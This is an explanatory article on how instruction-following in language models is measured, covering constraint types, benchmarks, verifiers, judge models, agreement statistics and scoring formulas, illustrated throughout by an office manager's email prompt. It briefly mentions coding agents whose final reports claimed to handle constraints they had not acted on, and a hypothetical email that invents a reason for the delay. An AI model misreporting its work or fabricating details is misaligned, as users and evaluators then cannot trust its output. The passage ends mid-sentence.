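# Instruction-following and constraint satisfaction in large language models: how it is measured and where models fail

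## What does it mean for a model to satisfy a constraint?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the text a user types. Prompts usually ask for something, and many also set conditions on the answer, such as its length, its format, or words it must include or avoid. Researchers call the ability to do what a prompt asks and meet its conditions "instruction-following". Since 2023 they have measured it with a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring method.

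Two terms are needed from the start. The *request* is the task the user wants done, apart from any conditions on the answer. A *constraint* is one condition that the answer must meet. Take an office manager who types this:

> Write an email asking our supplier to move a delivery. Give the new date, 14 March, and the order number, 4417. Use exactly five sentences and a formal tone, and do not use the word "urgent".

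Suppose a user asks a model to write an email asking a supplier to move a delivery. The request has five constraints: the date, the order number, the sentence count, the tone and a banned word. The supplier cannot act without the date and the order number, so an annotator (a person who labels test data) would mark those two as primary requirements, the constraints that are essential to the user. The other three are secondary requirements, because the supplier can still move the delivery if, for example, the email has the wrong number of sentences.

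*U-Define* (2026), a study of planning tools built on language models, found that users saw some constraints as non-negotiable. They judged violations of these "hard" constraints more severely than violations of "soft" ones, and their satisfaction with the system fell more sharply. In a benchmark, though, an annotator has to guess which constraints matter most to users.

A request can also conflict with its constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Hardly anyone could write a usable recipe that way, so a response has to either make the recipe worse or break the rule.

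An answer satisfies a constraint when it has the property the constraint requires, and evaluators mostly treat this as a yes-or-no question. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Tencent AI Lab, applies this strictly. One of its prompts asks for ten hotel reviews of one sentence each, and if a single review runs to two sentences, the whole constraint counts as missed. By the same logic, a six-sentence email fails the office manager's sentence count, no matter how close it came. The verdict comes from either a verifier, which is a program that tests the answer mechanically, or a judge model, which is a second language model that reads the answer and decides. A model satisfies constraints only in the sense that its answers do so at some rate over many prompts.

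### What the prompt states and what the user expects

The office manager also expects things the prompt doesn't state, such as that the email will be in a language the supplier reads and won't invent a reason for the change. An email that made up a warehouse fire to explain the change could still meet all five constraints.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes between a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata". Immediate desires are the outcomes the user asks for, and final goals are the objectives behind the request. Background desiderata are standards the user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed probably does not want the code rewritten in a different programming language. Explicit constraints belong with the immediate desires,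 but even they need some interpretation. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from.

Violating an unstated expectation can have worse consequences than violating a stated one. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) use the instruction "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user expects the model to keep active projects and files that have no backup but doesn't say so. They tested 16 models on 205 scenarios of this kind. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of them. These were hard cases, since they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed.

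In ordinary work, what a prompt states often differs from what the task needs. For *BASIS* (2026), annotators read 100 software-engineering sessions between users and AI coding agents and judged that 47 began with an instruction that was incomplete, incorrect or both. Following the instruction literally would not have been enough in any of those 47. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which draws on the same collection of sessions, reports that about 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from what came before. Presumably, the agent has to ask about the rest or the user has to state them unprompted.

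Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as advising travellers, and omitted some of them from each prompt. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Developers cannot rely on these defaults, because they changed between prompts and between model versions.

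Most of the benchmarks that follow score only what the prompt states. A perfect result on them is compatible with the warehouse fire.

### From rating answers to checking constraints

In early evaluations of instruction-following, a person or a model scored each answer as a whole or picked the better of two. Qin and colleagues object that comparing *N* models in pairs requires on the order of *N*² comparisons, and that a single score doesn't show why an answer received it: an email scored 4 out of 5 might have a clumsy phrase or might lack the order number. At Google, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) had already tried a narrower approach in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, contains only constraints that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, with 25 kinds in 541 prompts. This made the verdicts objective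 and repeatable but left out tone and much else that users care about. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a judge model for open-ended answers, so it could also test constraints on style and situation. It added constraints to each prompt one at a time, up to five, to find where a model starts to fail. InFoBench followed in 2024 with 500 prompts split into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, a format now called a checklist.

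CFBench, also from 2024, widened the range of constraint types and gave each item on the checklist a priority. By 2025 IFEval had largely stopped being a useful test, and Pyatkin and colleagues noted scores above 80% from models as small as 2 billion parameters. They suspected that models had learned its 25 kinds of constraint rather than the general skill. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new kinds, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Newer models score much higher, and Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3%.

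These benchmarks differ in whether they check that the response does the requested task. InFoBench's first question about the hotel prompt is whether the text includes hotel reviews. IFEval's programs check only the constraints, so a five-sentence poem about the sea that avoids the word "urgent" would pass two of the checks on the office manager's prompt and lose no points for not being an email.

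### Ten types of constraint

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Baichuan and Peking University, divides constraints into ten types, the finest classification of the five. The examples below are slightly shortened from the paper, and the last column gives the number of constraints of each type in the benchmark.

| Type | What it governs | Example | Number |
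|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Words, elements or themes that must appear | Include the word "beautiful" | 1,385 |
| Numerical | Count of words, sentences, paragraphs or documents | A 50-word poem | 559 |
| Style | Tone, genre, audience or author to imitate | An angry and sarcastic letter | 413 |
| Format | Layout or data format | Keywords in JSON, a text format that programs can read | 411 |
| Linguistic | Language, grammar, word forms or sound | Everything in lowercase English | 302 |
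| Situation | A role or circumstances that the answer must fit | You are Confucius; how do you decide? | 214 |
| Example | A pattern to pick up from samples | Some inputs with their outputs, then a new input | 197 |
| Inverse | What the answer must leave out | Do not answer political topics | 240 |
| Contradictory | Conditions that exclude each other | A five-character quatrain of 1,000 words | 227 |
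| Rule | A procedure that the prompt lays down | Each answer adds 1, so 1 + 1 = 3; what is 2 + 3? | 160 |

A five-character quatrain is a Chinese verse form with four lines of five characters each, so it cannot be 1,000 words long. In the rule example, the correct reply is 6 because the prompt changes how addition works.

The office manager's prompt uses four of the types. The date and order number are content constraints, the five-sentence length is a numerical constraint, the formal tone is a style constraint and the ban on "urgent" is an inverse constraint. The prompt is also a typical size, since CFBench prompts average 4.24 constraints and 1.84 primary requirements. The published version of *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) opens with a longer sample, which asks for an overview of the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump. Two of the eight items on its checklist are primary: the answer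 must be about the shooting, and it must cover aspects such as the cause, course of events and impact. Secondary items include giving the cause in JSON, describing the course of events in three sentences and staying under 500 words. The sample answer describes the course of events in two sentences, so it fails that item however good the rest is.

Zhang and colleagues derived the types from about 800,000 queries that people had sent to language-model websites over six months and some 300,000 items from standard language-processing tasks such as classification. (The total is 1.1 million in the appendix and the flow chart, but several million in the main text.) They removed very long, very short and near-duplicate entries, which left around 30,000 instructions. GPT-4 then broke these down into about 5,000 different "atomic" constraints, the smallest conditions that can stand alone. Three experts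 cut the list to 1,000 and sorted it into the ten types and 25 subtypes.

So the constraint types come from real use, at least in Chinese, but their proportions in the table do not. Half of CFBench's 1,000 prompts come from real-life scenarios and half from language-processing tasks. The team used language models to add constraints to prompts that were too simple, and annotators then checked and corrected the results. The team also deliberately balanced the types. The count of 227 contradictory constraints therefore reflects how often CFBench tests for contradiction, and is little evidence of how often users contradict themselves.

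The types overlap. Banning a word constrains content as much as requiring one does. "Contradictory" describes a relation between constraints, as when a prompt asks for a quatrain of 1,000 words. Other benchmarks also classify constraints differently. IFEval puts forbidden words under "keywords", along with required ones. FollowBench treats a limit of 20 words per table entry as a format constraint, while CFBench would call it numerical. In InFoBench, one question can have up to three labels, so a request for a critique of van Gogh's *Starry Night* counts as both content and format. A finding that models are weak at "format" may therefore be about JSON in one paper and length in another, so it helps to check the actual constraints before comparing the two.

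### What one missed constraint costs

A person can often fix a small violation. The office manager can delete "urgent" before sending the email. But if the order number is missing and nobody notices, the supplier has to write back to ask for it, or moves the wrong delivery.

Software now often passes a model's answer straight to another program, which tolerates fewer errors than a human reader does. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on business uses of this kind. In one task, a customer-support agent must collect 10 to 15 details in a fixed order, asking one question per turn. The paper notes that an answer in the wrong format can break the next program even when its facts are right, and that one missing mandatory element can make an otherwise correct output unusable. Of the 11 models tested, mostly from 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score, at 74.0%.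 That score also covers other skills, such as sorting tables and declining questions the model cannot answer, so it is only a rough guide to how well models handle constraints.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) describes a newer and more concrete case. The prompt asked a GPT-5.6 model for an identifier, a short label that a program uses to refer to a thing, and required it to begin with a lowercase letter. The item to be labeled had a street address for a name. The model returned "888_7th_avenue", which accurately represented the name. The checking program rejected it because it begins with a digit, but would have accepted "building_888_7th_avenue".

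Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and recorded 1,126 failures in 3,997 attempts, or 28%. This is the failure rate per attempt, not per question, since every failure triggers another attempt. Verma gave the models instructions only in the prompt and did not test the modes some providers offer that force the output into a given structure.

The failures are a good reason to check constraints one at a time. In 681 of them, the model had wrapped its JSON in code-block markers, which the checking program could not read. When Verma removed the markers, only 48.0% of these answers passed. The others had also broken a second constraint, usually a length limit, which the original error message did not include. One of the checks was not stated in the prompt, so only a failed check could reveal it.

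Each failure also requires another call to the model. Verma's procedure had three steps, so a run without failures took three attempts. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

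## How does an evaluator decide whether one constraint was met?

An evaluator can leave a constraint to a program (a verifier) or to a judge model. Take the office manager's prompt again, and suppose a model replies with this email:

> Dear Ms. Reyes,
>
> I am writing about order no. 4417. We would like to move its delivery to 14 March. Could you let us know whether that date is possible? If it is not, please suggest another. Thank you for your help.
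>
> Kind regards,
> Dana Cole

A person would count five sentences. A program that counts full stops and question marks gets seven, because it includes the stops in "Ms." and "no.". A program that knows common abbreviations gets five or six, depending on whether it treats the sign-off as a sentence. Searching for the banned word is easier, but the programmer still has to decide whether "Urgent" or "urgently" breaks the rule. Programs can also search for the date and order number, though a search for "14 March" would miss "March 14".

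A simple count can't determine whether the tone is formal, so the evaluator gives a judge model the prompt, the email and a question such as "Is the email written in a formal tone?", and the model replies yes or no. The evaluator doesn't have to define formality, but nobody can look up what the judge counts as formal, so the evaluator has to compare its answers with people's.

### IFEval's strict and loose checks

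IFEval relies entirely on verifiers, which check features such as keywords, length, language, capital letters, JSON output and the exact words that end an answer. Zhou and colleagues made its prompts by adding one to three constraints to simple requests. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited every prompt by hand.

The strict check runs on the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it fails some answers that a reader would accept. In one example, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text can make the email fail.

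The loose check allows for this by removing up to three things from an answer: the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."). The program tries all eight combinations of these removals, including no removal, and the answer passes if any of the resulting versions does.

The loose check passes good answers that the strict check wrongly fails, but it also passes some bad ones. Suppose the office manager's email had six sentences, the last a postscript on its own line. The loose check would delete the postscript, count five sentences and pass the email. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

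In 2023 tests, the strict and loose checks gave similar results. GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of individual constraints on the strict check and 85.4% on the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, satisfied 55.8% and 59.1%.

### What counts as a word, a list or a first line

Verdicts also depend on conventions that few users think about. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, examined a checker that had scored small Qwen models on Chinese prompts. Two AI auditors, a Claude model and a GPT model, reviewed a sample of its verdicts, including 94 that reported violations of constraints on the answer's structure, such as the number of list items. The Claude model judged only 30 of these 94 verdicts correct. It found that the checker had measured wrongly in 49 cases, for example by not recognizing a numbered list as a list or a first line as a title. It attributed the other 15 to a misreading of the prompt.

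Yuan then corrected the checker so that, among other changes, it no longer counted punctuation toward an answer's length. The number of Qwen2.5-7B answers that passed every check rose from 186 to 209 out of 329, a gain of seven percentage points, although the answers themselves were unchanged. The corrected checker was right on 173 of 176 audited verdicts, up from 114. But those same verdicts had revealed the checker's faults, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

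In *CAPITU*, a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, one answer had to begin with the word "Observando". The checking program failed the answer because it counted "#", the mark that turns a line into a heading, as the first word.

A person rechecked some of the verdicts in *CAPITU* (2026) and disagreed with eight, all cases where the program had failed an answer that the person would have passed. The person overturned none of the 53 passes. Yuan's auditors likewise found no measurement errors in 60 passes. These samples are small, and a true error rate of about 5% could still produce no errors in 60. But both checks suggest that verifiers err mainly by failing good answers, so a model's true rate is probably a little higher than its strict score. *CAPITU* estimates that fixing the faults would add one or two points for most models.

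Sometimes the test itself is broken. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a small number of flawed cases in IFEval. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

### Judging with a checklist

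InFoBench, CFBench and AdvancedIF all use a judge model and a checklist, but they differ in who writes the checklist and how the judge works through it.

A subject expert wrote each of the harder InFoBench prompts and its yes-or-no questions, and a second expert checked them. GPT-4 then answers the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in its context. For the office manager's prompt, it might first judge whether the text is an email, then whether it asks the supplier to move a delivery, and later whether the tone is formal.

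CFBench gives GPT-4o the prompt, the answer and the whole checklist together, and GPT-4o marks each item 0 or 1. Language models drafted the checklists and annotators corrected them. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and Zhang and colleagues list their reliance on a single judge as a limitation.

Human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts in *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), along with a rubric for each, a checklist of up to 20 criteria. The same person wrote each prompt and its rubric, so the criteria should match what the writer meant. The rubric for an answer about hiking in the Ozarks, for example, includes criteria that the answer recommend five to eight hikes, put each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header, and list the hikes from shortest to longest.

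AdvancedIF uses o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to judge each criterion separately. An answer succeeds only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 scored 77.9% on this measure and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.7%. The prompts are harder than ordinary ones because experts kept only those on which a model had failed.

### How often judges agree with people

The plainest way to test a judge is to count how often its verdicts match a person's. That number can mislead, because two judges who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

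κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives a "yes" verdict. Suppose a judge model and a person each pass 80% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement.

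For CFBench, Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 between GPT-4o and three experts, which measures agreement on whole answers rather than on single constraints. The experts scored each of 100 answers 0 or 1, and the researchers compared these scores with the pass or fail that GPT-4o's checklist produced under CFBench's priority-weighted rule. All 100 answers came from one fairly weak model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The checklist improved agreement, since kappa fell to 0.60 when GPT-4o scored the answers directly.

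Checklists also help human evaluators agree. Qin and colleagues had three experts assess five models' answers to 50 prompts, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. The experts' agreement on which of two answers was better, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.284 with single scores and 0.532 with questions. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions (93% for easy prompts and 87% for hard ones), while paid crowd workers matched it on 84%. The experts' work cost an estimated $1,416 and GPT-4's cost $19.40, which largely explains why benchmarks use judge models.

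Newer results are similar. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the judge agreed with the consensus of five people on 89.4% of 480 checklist items (kappa 0.78). The judge was more lenient than people when an agent's final report acknowledged a constraint that the agent had not acted on. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models design software specifications, two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75. A single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer almost as well, with an average kappa of 0.74.

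AdvancedIF's judge looks weaker. The paper compares o3-mini's verdicts with human labels and reports an F1 score of 0.723. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.515 before it was trained on human verdicts and 0.728 afterward. With a judge this imperfect, I would not read much into the three-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

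### Ranking answers that are nearly as good as each other

Similar answers are harder for judges to compare. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 judge models on such comparisons, using 842 prompts and 6,011 answers. The prompts average 5.38 constraints each. A little under half are single messages, and the rest include earlier conversation turns or a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model).

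For each prompt, one of 16 models wrote eight answers. Using the same model for all eight kept differences in style and writing quality small. If a prompt came with a checking program, the researchers ran it on the answers. For the other prompts, two of 22 recruited college students independently judged each answer.

The researchers then paired the answers and called one better only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more, so they didn't have to decide whether a missing date is worse than a casual tone. Two annotators checked each pair, and the 71.2% on which both agreed became the benchmark's 9,145 pairs.

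A judge checks each answer against the checklist, and the answer's score is the share of items it passes. Wen and colleagues compared the resulting order with the human pairs using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, 0.609 means that about 80% of pairs match the human order. The table shows selected results. The human baseline comes from annotators who had not worked on the benchmark.

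| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The judges' main weakness is identifying violations. Their scores for met constraints are high, but a judge that marked every constraint as met would also score roughly 0.85 on these, because about 75% of the constraints in the benchmark were met. Llama-3.3-70B does no better than this baseline. Scores for violated constraints differ much more between judges, and even people reach only 0.744.

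Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst on style and situation constraints, such as a role to play, where they also fell furthest behind people. Their rankings were worse when prompts had more constraints and when stronger models had written the answers. The second weakness is a problem for anyone comparing the best models.

How the evaluator uses the judge also matters. GPT-5-mini's correlation was 0.519 when it used a checklist and 0.456 when it compared whole answers in pairs. GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.422, but it fell to 0.284 with reasoning switched off and rose to 0.484 with a majority vote over seven runs. None of the reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers, exceeded 0.2. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do somewhat better.

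Judges fall far short of people in IF-RewardBench but match them in SLR-Eval because the two benchmarks measure different things. SLR-Eval measures agreement on single criteria, while IF-RewardBench tests how judges rank answers. Two answers may differ in only one constraint, so a single missed violation can turn a correct ranking into a tie. A judge can therefore be good enough to estimate a model's average score but still be unreliable at picking the better of two similar answers.

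### Turning a prompt into formal checks

An evaluator can also combine programs and judges on the same prompt. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that does this without a human-written checklist. "Neuro-symbolic" means it combines a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic.

On the office manager's prompt it would work roughly like this:

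1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that says how they combine. Here the formula is simply that all five must hold.
2. The model sorts the constraints into those that code can test, such as the sentence count, and those that depend on meaning, such as the tone.
3. For each constraint that code can test, the model writes a short Python program. If the program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it, and after that a judge takes over.
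4. For each constraint on meaning, the model writes a question for a judge.
5. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts and reports which constraints failed.

The formula matters more when one constraint depends on another. Suppose the office manager had added, "If the new date is a Monday, ask for an afternoon delivery." An email with a Tuesday date would satisfy this constraint without mentioning the afternoon.

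Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 English writing answers, of which 391 met all their constraints and 429 did not. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, NSVIF reached an F1 score of 94.8%. GPT-4.1 as a plain judge, asked for one verdict on the whole answer, reached 69.1%. NSVIF passed 23 of the 429 bad answers, while the plain judge passed 347. Wen and colleagues found the same tendency to miss violations.

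That comparison favors NSVIF, since a plain judge with no checklist is a weak baseline. A fairer comparison is with a version of NSVIF that kept the formula but sent every constraint to the judge. That version scored 84.0%, so writing code for the countable constraints accounts for about 11 points. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the length of a text instead of counting the words as a program does.

In all 23 bad answers that NSVIF passed, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while copying it into the checking program, so the program tested the altered version instead of the real answer. The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain judge, largely because GPT-4o-mini sorted constraints into the wrong group in 508 of the 820 prompts. For example, it treated a constraint on the topic as something code could test, and wrote a program that only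 looked for the word "education".

The test also suits NSVIF because eight of its ten constraint types are countable, and the other two, tone and topic, are the ones the researchers considered least subjective. NSVIF may gain much less on prompts about style or situation, where it still relies on a judge. When a model writes its own sentence counter, the code still depends on the same choices about "Ms." and sign-offs that a human programmer faces, and those choices will probably go unreported.

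### What each method is good for

A fixed verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and anyone can read its code to find out why. Judge models are less consistent. In *SLR-Eval*, nine model judgments of the same answer were unanimous on 85.8% of criteria. Taking a majority vote helps, but it requires nine judgments instead of one.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges get worse as prompts get longer. Wen and colleagues found that they do. Su and colleagues saw no clear trend between two and ten constraints, either for NSVIF or for the plain judge, but their prompts used a narrower range of constraints, and the plain judge already did badly at every length. I give more weight to Wen and colleagues' result because it covers more judges and more kinds of prompt.

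If an answer had to meet every constraint to pass, a judge would be less reliable on prompts with more constraints, even if its accuracy on each one stayed the same. A judge that is right on 90% of constraints, with independent errors, would assess all five of the office manager's constraints correctly 59% of the time. With ten constraints, that would fall to 35%.

This is a good reason to have a program check everything it can. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) use programs to check the formatting, vocabulary and sentence-structure constraints in their benchmark, and leave tone and meaning to a judge model. Programs can even check some constraints that sound like matters of taste. One constraint in the benchmark is that text must be easy to read, defined as a score between 70 and 80 on the Flesch scale, a formula based on the length of words and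 sentences. The office manager's "formal tone" has no such formula, so it still needs a judge.

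## How are several verdicts combined into one score?

Suppose the office manager's email has six sentences instead of five but meets the other four constraints. Depending on how the evaluator combines the five verdicts, the email gets 80%, zero, or a pass.

The 80% is a per-constraint rate, the share of constraints that a model's answers meet. The zero comes from the all-constraints rate, the share of prompts whose answers meet every constraint. The pass comes from the priority-weighted rate, which counts a prompt as passed if the answer meets all the primary requirements and enough of the secondary ones.

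### Formulas and names

Let m be the number of prompts in a benchmark, nᵢ the number of constraints in prompt i, and kᵢ the number of those that the model's answer meets. There are two ways to calculate the per-constraint rate, so the three families give four formulas:

- Per-constraint rate, averaged within prompts = (1/m) × Σ (kᵢ / nᵢ)
- Per-constraint rate, pooled = Σ kᵢ / Σ nᵢ
- All-constraints rate = (number of prompts where kᵢ = nᵢ) / m
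- Priority-weighted rate = (number of prompts that pass the priority rule) / m

Nearly every paper has its own names for these scores, and some reuse a name for a different formula. CFBench's "constraint satisfaction rate" (CSR) averages within each prompt first, then across prompts. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts with contradictory constraints, also reports a CSR, but pools the constraints from all prompts. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) calls the per-constraint rate "marginal CSR" and the all-constraints rate "strict CSR".

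| Benchmark or paper | Per-constraint rate | How it combines prompts | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instruction-level accuracy | Pools | Prompt-level accuracy |
| FollowBench | SSR (soft satisfaction rate) | Either way, same result at each level | HSR (hard satisfaction rate) |
| InFoBench | DRFR (decomposed requirements following ratio) | Pools | None |
| CFBench | CSR | Averages within prompts | ISR (instruction satisfaction rate) |
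| ConInstruct | CSR | Pools | None |
| Vasileva | mCSR | Pools | sCSR |

Only CFBench has a priority-weighted rate, the "priority satisfaction rate" (PSR). The word "instruction" can also be confusing because IFEval and CFBench use it differently. IFEval uses it for a single constraint, so "instruction-level accuracy" is a per-constraint rate, while CFBench uses it for the whole prompt, so the "instruction satisfaction rate" is the strict measure.

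### How far apart the two rates can be

A per-constraint rate only loosely limits the share of answers that meet every constraint. If every prompt has n constraints and the per-constraint rate is c, the all-constraints rate can range from 1 − n(1 − c), or zero if that is negative, to c. With five constraints and a per-constraint rate of 80%, the all-constraints rate is 0% if every answer misses one constraint, and 80% if a fifth of the answers miss all five and the rest miss none. If misses were independent, it would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

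In IFEval, the gap between the share of constraints satisfied and the share of prompts fully satisfied is modest because its prompts have few constraints. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that, on the strict check, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of individual constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of prompts. The gap was wider for PaLM 2 S, at 55.8% of constraints and 43.1% of prompts.

The choice of rate can also change which model scores higher. *SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added constraints to 2,527 science questions. In biology, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a higher per-constraint rate than InternVL3.5-14B, 83.9% against 80.5%. But its misses were spread over more answers, so it scored lower on the strict measure, 49.2% against 58.6%.

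Vasileva's ranking of 15 models has a larger reversal, though part of it may be an artifact. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on the all-constraints rate (39.4%) and eleventh on the per-constraint rate (42.1%). The prompts required answers to be inside tags, which Gemini used only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the verifiers checked the whole response, which could include the model's reasoning. That extra text can break several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a ban on a letter, so Gemini's misses were probably concentrated in the untagged answers.

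The strict measure is also coarser. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do research tasks, has 75 tasks in its main evaluation, so each one is worth 1.3 points on the strict measure. It runs the evaluation three times and reports the average and the spread.

### Averaging within prompts or pooling

Averaging within prompts gives every prompt the same weight, while pooling gives every constraint the same weight. This makes no difference if all prompts have the same number of constraints, but otherwise it can reverse a ranking. Take a benchmark of two prompts, one with two constraints and one with eight:

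| | Short prompt | Long prompt | Averaged within prompts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 75% | 60% |
| Model B | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 69% | 80% |

Model A is better if a short prompt matters as much as a long one, and Model B is better if the goal is to meet the most constraints in total.

InFoBench pools the verdicts from all its prompts, so the hard prompts dominate the score. They make up 248 of the 500 prompts but supply 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, or 69%. A model that met 90% of the requirements on every easy prompt and 80% on every hard one would score 83% with pooling, but 85% if the verdicts were averaged within each prompt and then across prompts.

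Shen and colleagues report both ways of calculating the score for the same answers. In chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Grok-4-Fast with averaging within prompts (65.8% to 65.6%) and one percentage point lower with pooling (66.4% to 67.4%). These differences are too small for either ranking to mean much.

A per-constraint rate pooled across prompts can also fall below the all-constraints rate. Suppose a model satisfies the only constraint in one prompt and misses all nine in another. It has fully satisfied half of the prompts but met only a tenth of the constraints. Calculating the rate within each prompt and then averaging across prompts would give 50%, and this average can never be lower than the all-constraints rate.

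This probably explains an odd tie in Vasileva's data, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 22.4% on both measures. Vasileva's prompts have between one and 12 constraints, and pooling gives each 12-constraint prompt, the kind on which the model did worst, 12 times the weight of a prompt with one. If the per-constraint rate were averaged within prompts instead, the tie would mean that the model met either all or none of the constraints in every answer.

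The evaluator also has to decide what to do with constraints that don't apply. The earlier condition "If the new date is a Monday, ask for an afternoon delivery" doesn't apply when the date is a Tuesday. An evaluator could still count it as met, and the six-sentence email would score 5 out of 6, or 83%. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, instead leaves out any condition that was never triggered, which would keep the email's score at 4 out of 5.

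Splitting the checklist differently has a similar effect. An InFoBench-style checklist also covers the request itself, so for the office manager's prompt it might add "Is it an email?" and "Does it ask the supplier to move a delivery?" The same email would then score 6 out of 7, or 86%. It still fails the strict measure with either choice. Per-constraint rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even when the formula is the same.

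### Counting levels in a row

FollowBench has a further score, based on its five levels of one added constraint each. The consistent satisfaction level, or CSL, is the number of levels that a model clears in a row, starting from level 1. If Lᵢ is that number for request i and there are g requests, then:

CSL = (1/g) × Σ Lᵢ

A model that passes levels 1 and 2, fails level 3, and passes levels 4 and 5 scores 2 for that request. If it fails level 1, it scores 0 regardless of how it does on later levels.

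In 2023, GPT-4-Preview-1106 had the highest CSL of 13 models, at 3.3. It met every constraint on 61.9% of the level-5 prompts, so an upper limit of about three added constraints, as Jiang and colleagues interpret the score, is too strong a reading. They also found that after failing a level, the model failed every higher level in only 42.2% of cases. In most of the others, then, it passed at least one higher level, which CSL does not count. Its all-constraints rates over the five levels add up to an average of about 3.7 levels cleared in any order.

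A CSL of 3.3 is better understood as a measure of how early the first failure tends to come. It averages over requests where the model passed all five levels and others where it failed at the first. Measuring how quickly scores fall as prompts gain constraints requires the results at each level.

### CFBench's priority rule

The strict measure treats a missing order number and a sixth sentence as equally bad. CFBench's PSR is an attempt to separate them. For each prompt, the evaluator does the following:

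1. Check the primary requirements. If the answer misses any of them, the prompt scores 0 and fails.
2. Otherwise, calculate A, the share of secondary requirements that the answer meets.
3. Calculate the score, 0.5 + 0.5A.
4. Pass the prompt if the score is above 0.8, and fail it if not.

PSR is the share of prompts that pass. The formula in step 3 matters little because the last step turns the score into a pass or a fail. A score above 0.8 means that A is above 0.6, so a prompt passes if the answer meets every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones.

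The office manager's prompt has two primary requirements, the date and the order number, and three secondary ones. Different misses lead to these results:

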